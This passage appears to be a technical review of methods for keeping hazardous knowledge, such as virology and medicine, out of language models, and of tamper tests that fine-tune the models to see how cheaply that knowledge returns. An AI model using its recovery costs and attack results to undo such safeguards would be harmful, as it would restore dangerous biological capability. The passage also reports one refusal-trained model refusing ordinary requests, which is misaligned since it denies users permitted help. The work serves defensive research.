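Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weak-filter model had a higher average than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA seems unstable, because the unfiltered model's score on it dropped from 63% to 47% during the second training phase, so the higher average does not show that filtering helps.

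### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, Circuit Breaking looks at least as good as filtering. The method, which resembles RMU, trains small additions to the weights that make the hidden states on forget-set text perpendicular to their original direction and keep the hidden states on other text unchanged. The version with adversarial training also perturbs the hidden states during training, in ways chosen to bring out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model learns to resist these perturbations.

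The team then fine-tuned every model on the 24,453 papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions come. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far more than in earlier tests of such safeguards. The model protected by Circuit Breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level "after only a minor amount of tampering", according to the team's account of *Deep Ignorance* for a general audience. The filtered models also improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

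The two methods differed even more clearly when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Those articles can't have taught the models much specialist biology, so the Circuit Breaking models must have had the knowledge all along. Deeb and Roger used the same reasoning when they retrained unlearned models on unrelated facts. By this test, filtering produces deeper ignorance than Circuit Breaking does.

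It is less clear how much protection this gives. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. It concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, although the filtered models had still not caught up by the end of the run. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that more training steps would cost little, but argues that good data would be the bottleneck, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) objects that the gap in recovery may be partly due to how the weights are scaled, and not only to missing information.

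Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. Circuit Breaking does, but fine-tuning can remove it, so the team recommends combining the two. The team also tried to strengthen filtering by adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio. They suspect the false papers made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

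### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two concerns the subject. It can also miss stray sentences in documents about something else. GPT-2's developers, for example, found that the model had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

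They tried two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the whole text but gets no training on predicting the medical tokens:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Token removal also replaces the medical tokens in the context with a placeholder. For example, suppose "inserted the catheter" is marked as medical in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home". Under masking, those words are still in the context when the model learns to predict "and went home", so it may learn something about them, whereas removal leaves only placeholders there.

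They labelled the tokens using about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule catches whole phrases, not just words like "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels, because running the autoencoder over the full corpus would have taken too much compute.

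The headline result is a loss of compute efficiency. For a filtered model trained with compute C, they found how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well, and calculated

slowdown = C / C(unfiltered, same medical loss)

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

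The figure of 7,000 is probably a rough estimate. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute would have about 20 million parameters, but the smallest they trained for this comparison had 61 million, so the estimate seems to extend the trend below the sizes they measured. Prediction loss also favours their method somewhat, because the filter works by preventing the model from being trained to predict exactly these tokens.

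Question answering is a fairer test. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. When the models wrote free-form answers to common health questions, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers as 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

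Some of these answers suggest ignorance of the whole topic, not just of facts. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", which puts the condition in the wrong category. Another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips, which is at least the right kind of answer. This partly supports the earlier prediction that a model that doesn't know a subject would fail to understand some of its terms but still follow questions whose vocabulary is shared with other subjects. However, these models are small, and the unfiltered one presumably makes some similar errors.

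To measure how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

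The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low, given how far filtering outlasted Circuit Breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that the filters let through different amounts of relevant text. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test set but also flagged many irrelevant ones, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to balance missed documents against false alarms. The studies also measured different things, and a model can get better at predicting medical prose without learning the answers to exam questions.

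In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical text, but added training steps during pretraining to suppress the subject. They report that, at 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover the medical knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone.

### Filtering proteins

Protein language models give a cleaner test, because a database already records which organism each protein comes from. These models read proteins as strings of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones, so the subject cannot leak back in through news articles or textbooks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 315 billion tokens with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives,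 which together made up 4.8% of the entries.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. When the training data excluded viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives, the improvement was only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the improvements were nearly identical (0.232 and 0.231). Larger models therefore learn more from viral data when they have it, and other proteins can make up for only part of its absence.

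The effect was uneven across virus families, which the averages don't show. At 3 billion parameters, the retroviruses alone accounted for over three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had harmed mutation prediction. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so performance had the most room to fall there.

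Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. The compute needed to match the unfiltered model on hidden amino acids rose steeply with size:

| Model size | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

An exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The team estimates that recovery cost $47–79 for the largest model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so recovery took less than half a percent of that computation.

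These results are compatible with those of *Deep Ignorance*, even though *Deep Ignorance* stresses how well filtering resists tampering and the protein team stresses how easily it can be undone. The protein team fine-tuned for about 1.3 billion tokens, over four times the longest run in *Deep Ignorance*. The text-trained models might also have caught up with more fine-tuning. Data are also easier to get for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

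Rathi and Radford found that recovery takes a smaller share of the pretraining budget as models grow, while the protein team found that it takes a larger share. These results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more tokens, whereas the protein team trained all its models on the same number. The training needed for recovery can increase with model size and still be a smaller share of the pretraining budget if that budget increases faster.

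### Precise knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has a worse record with toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Before any steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic but also better at recognising toxicity. When the team then steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none.

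Their explanation concerns how a network fits many features into a limited number of dimensions. They define the entanglement of a feature i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1 in the hidden state. If the directions for toxicity and for medicine have a dot product of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for medicine. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in training started out more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the team added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text has no clean direction for developers to push against. The evidence from the language models themselves is weaker. Adding 25% of 4chan text improved the average accuracy of toxicity probes by only about one percentage point, although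 more of the probes became highly accurate.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also found that removing harmful text was not enough. Training on only the safest part of the web data made a model less safe. The researchers did better by rewriting harmful pages to explain the dangers, adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and tagging the harmful text that remained. Together with filtering, these steps cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%.

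*Deep Ignorance* offers a conjecture that would reconcile these results with its own. Filtering works against precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not against tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, that don't depend on precise knowledge. This makes sense because a model missing thousands of facts has to learn each of them, while a model that can already write insults and follow instructions needs to learn only when to do so, and a few examples may be enough for that.

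To test the conjecture, the team took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They put harmful requests to both and had another language model score the answers, with higher scores for more harmful compliance:

| Model | No attack | Examples of compliance in the prompt | After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
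| Unfiltered | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Filtered | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when nobody tried to change its behaviour. When someone did, it did worse than the unfiltered model if the prompt contained examples, and no better after fine-tuning. This fits the conjecture but does not isolate the effect of filtering. Judging by its file name, the "filtered" model had also trained on the rewritten pages, the refusals and the tags. The comparison with biology has a further problem, because the size of the model, the breadth of the filter and the test all differ.

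Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, which suggests that a model need not know a subject to behave well on it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

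Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words that were in its training data from words that weren't. Other researchers have found similar signals of unfamiliarity for names. This distinction would not help with toxicity, because toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words arranged in a hostile way. The signal is also coarse. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

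This account supports the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, but Rathi and Radford expect filtering to work for some tendencies too, such as those a model might learn from stories about misbehaving AI. A proper test would filter one precise subject and one tendency out of the same corpus, equally thoroughly and with no other safety training, and compare how hard each is to restore. The protein results also suggest that the conjecture needs a limit. Knowledge of viral proteins is very precise, and filtering removed it, but restoring it cost less than $80.

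### What filters remove by mistake

The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed a lot of harmless text. Even the weak filter rejected a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. In a test set of papers and web pages, only 44% of the documents that the keyword list flagged were on the subject.

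On actual web text, the share was probably much lower. The team also trained a model with a more lenient filter, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be on the subject. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list. Going by the classifier's ratings, only about one in nine of the documents withheld from the main models probably concerned dangerous biology.

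The lenient filter lowered the fill-in score from 36.3% to 29.4%, almost 60% of the strong filter's reduction. The strong filter achieved the rest by discarding about eight more documents for each one that the lenient filter caught. This may be because documents on related subjects also mention the facts in passing, or because the classifier missed relevant documents.

When the aim is ignorance, missing a relevant document does more harm than removing an irrelevant one. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if developers set it to remove far more text, but the model then loses more of what they wanted to keep. This loss harms large models less, because they learn more from the text that remains.

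A few missed documents may not matter much for a small model. Judging by Kandpal and colleagues' results, a filter that reduces a fact's appearances from a hundred to two may be almost as good as a perfect one. But larger models retain rarer facts, so a larger model could still learn the fact from those two documents. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and warn that filtering might become less effective again in models larger than any tested so far.

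Filtering probably removes more useful knowledge than the general scores show. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of one subject with little change in its average score. To measure the damage to ordinary biology, *Deep Ignorance* used only MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, so its measure does not include the loss of legitimate virology. The weak filter also rejected papers on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and lung transplants, subjects a medical assistant would need to know.

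Token filtering reduces this loss. Rathi and Radford tested it in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering. The protein filters caused almost no loss on non-viral proteins, perhaps because that subject has a much sharper boundary.

### What developers disclose

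Developers of commercial models publish too little to show how well their filters work. *Deep Ignorance* cites documents from 2025 in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None of the documents gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, how it did so, or how it measured the effect. The team's article on *Deep Ignorance* suggests that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

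Developers of biological models have said more. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers reported that this made it substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its performance on other proteins.

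## Ignorance produced by changing how the model is trained

Developers can change what a model learns from its training text instead of relying only on filtering that text. They can confine knowledge of the subject to weights that they later delete, or make the model worse at the subject at regular intervals during pretraining. They can also make a finished model unlearn the subject, then train a new model on its outputs.

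### Gradient routing

Every training example produces a gradient, which determines how much to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss. Normally, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked parts of the gradient so that text on a chosen subject changed only a chosen part of the network.

Their main test used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added spare neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch so that learning from certain words in the forest stories mainly changed the spare neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

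When the team labelled every forest story, filtering gave the most durable ignorance. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after they fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

The method also works on stories nobody labelled, which Cloud and colleagues explain by a process they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the spare neurons that help to predict forest stories in general. The spare neurons stay active on all text, so these features also help with the unlabelled stories. The model then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

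A comparison with a rival method, DEMix, supports this. DEMix uses a separate module for the labelled stories and switches it off for everything else, so the module can't help with unlabelled ones. DEMix failed as soon as any labels were missing.

The team also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on the biology papers behind WMDP-Bio. The effect became selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text. After further training on two biology examples, the loss on biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on web text was 0.03 higher.

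### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called Selective Gradient Masking. They set aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and treated three kinds of training example differently:

| Training example | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights the example can change |
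|---|---|---|
| Labelled as on the subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as other text | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |

The last row trains the network to manage without the weights that it will lose. After training, the team set those weights to zero.

The 2024 method blocked the error signal at the outputs of neurons. Blocking it there also changed the updates to earlier layers and did not protect the weights that carry a neuron's output back into the hidden state. Selective Gradient Masking computes the whole gradient as usual, then discards the part for the protected weights.

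The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The model had 64 million parameters, and the team set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They then left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

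For example, one model's training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, a fifth of the Spanish text. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by this definition.

To see why so little leaked, the team took a model trained with perfect labels and calculated the gradients that new stories would produce without masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the weights set aside for Spanish than in the rest of the network, and English stories did the opposite, as absorption predicts. The evidence is less clear for the rest of the network, where gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Shilov and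 colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Leakage fell as the team increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny. The measured leakage may also be too low. Deleting weights can make some words far too improbable, and the team corrected for this before measuring the loss in their other tests, but not when measuring leakage. Some of the apparent ignorance may therefore be an artefact of the deletion. The unlabelled Spanish was much like the labelled Spanish, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which might make less use of the weights set aside.

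### Biology on Wikipedia

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The model had 254 million parameters, and Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. The team compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each model, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well:

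| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high figure in the first column means the model knows little biology, and high figures in the other columns mean unwanted damage. The filters have negative figures in the last column because the compute they freed was used to train on more general text.

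Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It did much less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one. The weak filter already removed about 95% by this measure, so the gain is modest. The team argues that it would matter more for large models, which can learn from the few documents that a filter misses.

They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking needed 92 million tokens of biology, seven times the 13 million that the unfiltered model needed after unlearning with RMU. But the model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, and the one trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million, so the new method was about as durable as filtering. Undoing it took about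 two-thirds as much biology text as Wikipedia contains, which is about 137 million tokens by the team's labels.

Some of this durability could have come from the model being worse at everything. To check, the team fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model recovered in about as many steps as the weak-filter model, but its biology loss fell faster at first. The team infers that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

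Developers could also keep the model from before the deletion and offer it to approved users, such as medical researchers. With the standard settings this works badly, because a few neurons can't learn much biology. An ordinary model would need 85% less compute to reach the same knowledge of biology. With looser masking, it would need only 30% less to match the model from before the deletion, but still 88% less to match the model afterwards.

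Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model with a removable module for each of several subjects. One training run can then serve many groups of users, whereas filtering the training data requires a separate run for each group. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. The gap in ability on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, as it did with filtering. Their recovery test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more tokens would restore some of the knowledge.

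### Removable experts

These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge around inside models that had already been trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router chooses the experts that process each token.

Their method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most for text on the unwanted subject, relative to general text. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals. In further training, text on the subject updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send the subject's tokens to the new experts. The team then deletes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to remove any remaining knowledge of the subject.

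These are the scores on WMDP-Bio. The last two columns show what happened after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences left out:

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | RMU added | Fine-tuned after deletion | Fine-tuned before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
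| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes them again before release. The new experts absorb much of the knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise revive, so the released model scores lower than models made with any of the usable rival methods do after the same fine-tuning. RMU alone brought Qwen3.5's score down to 44.1%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%.

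However, someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the second-to-last column better indicates what they could recover. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so RMU had apparently only blocked knowledge that was still in the old experts and other shared weights.

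Deleting the new experts removed some knowledge, whereas deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score. But all three models still scored at least 62% without the new experts. It seems to be much harder to move knowledge out of weights that already hold it than to keep it out from the start.

### Gradient ascent during pretraining

For DETER, Glarou and Jaggi ranked web documents by how medical they were and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on these examples, which made the model worse at predicting them.

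The optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients to guide its next step. DETER uses separate records for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared one record, a small model became very poor at biology as well as medicine.

To measure recovery, the pair fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The last column gives DETER's figure as a share of its pretraining tokens, which numbered roughly 20 per parameter.

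| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER's share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, whereas Shilov and colleagues applied it to an unfiltered one, so the two RMU results measure different things.

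DETER's advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But the training needed to recover the knowledge did not grow as a share of pretraining, because the larger models trained on far more text. The trend rests on only four model sizes, with one pretraining run each, and suppression was weaker in the largest model. Even in that model, recovery took just 2.09 million tokens, so DETER's resistance to recovery is large only in comparison with filtering.

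The side effects were fairly small. At 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on general web text was 0.01 higher with DETER than in the unfiltered model, and 0.02 lower with filtering alone. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with DETER and by 0.44 with filtering alone, so the filter caused most of the damage to biology knowledge. RMU raised both losses more, by 0.06 on web text and 1.13 on biology answers.

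Suppression was harder to undo if it began late. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting 60% of the way through pretraining raised the effort needed for recovery from 13.5 to 16 times that needed after filtering, with the same number of suppression steps. But it also did more damage to biology, raising loss by 1.02 instead of 0.70. The pair suggest that a network early in training has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so suppression at that stage affects features they share. Larger models may separate them sooner, which would explain why waiting helped less in the 521-million-parameter model than in the one with 224 million.

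### Ignorance or an obstacle to learning

It is unclear whether DETER makes a model more ignorant. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on PubMed papers by 0.21, so the correct next token typically became about 1.2 times less probable. DETER raised it by 8.04, making the correct token about 3,100 times less probable.

A model that had never read about medicine would resemble the filtered model. Unlike the filtered model, the DETER model has learned to make the right words improbable when the text looks medical, which requires it to detect medical text. It isn't ignorant by the counterfactual definition, because it behaves very differently from a retain-only model. But it easily meets the dispositional definition, because it learns the subject much more slowly than the filtered model does.

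Most likely, the filter produces the ignorance and gradient ascent makes medicine harder to learn. The filter removed 99% of the medical documents in a test set, so gradient ascent probably had little medical knowledge to suppress.

A high loss alone does not create a lasting obstacle to relearning. In one test with a 113-million-parameter model, sharing the optimiser's record between the two kinds of step raised the PubMed loss by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate records. Yet recovery took almost the same number of tokens in both cases (about 1.6 times as many as with filtering), because most of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. DETER's durability must therefore involve more than very low probabilities for medical words.

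The obstacle also seems to fade. When the pair continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point of recovery, DETER's models remained worse at medical questions than those trained with document filtering, but ended up about level with those trained with token filtering, which uses no gradient ascent.

Fine-tuning a DETER model on text unrelated to medicine could separate the two effects. If its PubMed loss fell to the level of the filtered model, the obstacle would be a form of suppression, removable without any medical data. If the loss stayed high, the obstacle would be more deeply built into the network. Glarou and Jaggi did not run this test, and they leave open whether DETER changes how much the model knows or how the network organises that knowledge.

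An obstacle may be just as useful to a developer as ignorance if it lasts, but it is riskier to rely on. Someone might find a way around it without having to supply the knowledge, as they would for a model that lacked it.

### A new student for an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For each token, the student minimises

loss = Σ P(teacher) · log(P(teacher) / P(student))

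where the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models give every word the same probability.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that two models can behave alike and still differ in how deep their ignorance is. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a retain-only model on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the retain-only model. One was the bilingual model itself, and the other started from random weights.

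Both students matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had once known the language relearned it much faster than the student with random weights, which learned it about as slowly as the retain-only model. The same happened when the forget set was multiplication and division and the retain set was addition and subtraction.

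This suggests a remedy for shallow unlearning. A developer can suppress a subject in a model by ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh student on its outputs. The suppressed knowledge remains in the teacher's weights but has little effect on the probabilities that the student copies. In the extreme case that Reisizadeh and colleagues proved possible, the answer cannot be inferred from the output, so learning it would not reduce the student's loss. But a student that starts as a copy of the original model already has the knowledge, and minimizing the loss does not require removing it.

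The student can still learn the knowledge if some of it remains in the teacher's outputs. A teacher that had unlearned multiplication and division with RMU still answered 6.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for one trained towards uniform guesses. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the other student, though still more resistant than its own teacher. The RMU teacher also scored lower on addition and subtraction (62% compared with 80%), and the student inherits that kind of damage.

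Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO. They damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation:

θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0, the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from scratch. A higher α destroys more of the blocked knowledge but requires more distillation to restore the rest. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced ignorance as hard to reverse as that from retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

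English and Korean are much easier to separate than virology and the rest of biology. In a more realistic test on WMDP, the team applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B and made the unlearning more durable, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Some rival methods had a similar trade-off between durability and lost performance. The team attributes these results to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

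### Labels, compute and damage

The methods differ in what a developer must already have:

| Method | Labels needed | Computing cost | Damage in the most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | Much of the subject's text, and a sample of other text | About 5% loss of efficiency on general text | Large losses in neighbouring subjects |
| REX | A set of texts on the subject and a set of general texts | Further training of a finished model | MMLU 4–6 points lower |
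| DETER | A score for every document | About 2% more compute and 33–50% more memory | Small rise in loss on biology, mostly from the filter |
| UNDO | Under 0.01% of the training data | 60–80% of a new pretraining run, at full strength | MMLU 4.88% lower |

UNDO needs by far the fewest labels because distillation works on unlabelled text. Its compute figure leaves out training the original model, so a developer starting from nothing would need enough compute for nearly two pretraining runs. But many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them, unlearning the subject in the teacher first would add little compute.

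DETER depends most on accurate labels. If its classifier marks a useful document as medical, the filter removes it, and gradient ascent may also train the model against it. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression helps only if its effect extends beyond the text it was applied to. Selective Gradient Masking tolerates missed documents best, although it performed worse than a perfect filter on the text it was supposed to keep.

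In the biology tests of REX, most of the drop in the MMLU score came from neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop.

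## Facts a model can infer or look up

Filtering, unlearning and modified training all aim to leave a model without certain facts. But the model may still be able to infer a missing fact from others it has, in which case it isn't really ignorant of that fact. It may also read the fact in its prompt and answer correctly even though its weights lack it.

### One deleted fact and two that remain

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example from an invented family:

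- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

If unlearning deletes only the statement about Camila's child, anyone who gets the other two statements from the model can still deduce the missing one. To prevent this, unlearning must also delete the statement about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father.

Wu and colleagues call this stricter goal deep unlearning. Let K be the facts the model had, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules for inferring facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by these rules, in any number of steps. Deep unlearning of a fact k requires that

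k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

"Deep" in deep unlearning refers to logical connections between facts, whereas deep ignorance concerns whether the weights still contain the knowledge. A model that merely hides all three statements could look deeply unlearned but be only shallowly ignorant. Matching a retain-only model does not guarantee deep unlearning, because a retain-only model whose training text omitted only the statement about Camila's child could still deduce it.

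Even the family example is not a strict deduction, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes entailment, where some facts guarantee another, from evidence that only makes a fact more likely. A fixed set of rules handles entailment well, but much of what a model could infer about a real subject is probably not entailed by the facts it has.

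To test unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to make each model forget one relationship at a time, 55 in all. For each target they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction, and used the set that the method had come closest to removing:

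recall = (facts in the set that the method removed) / (facts in the set)

accuracy = (other facts the model kept) / (all other facts)

In the Camila example, removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2. Removing her husband as well gives 1.

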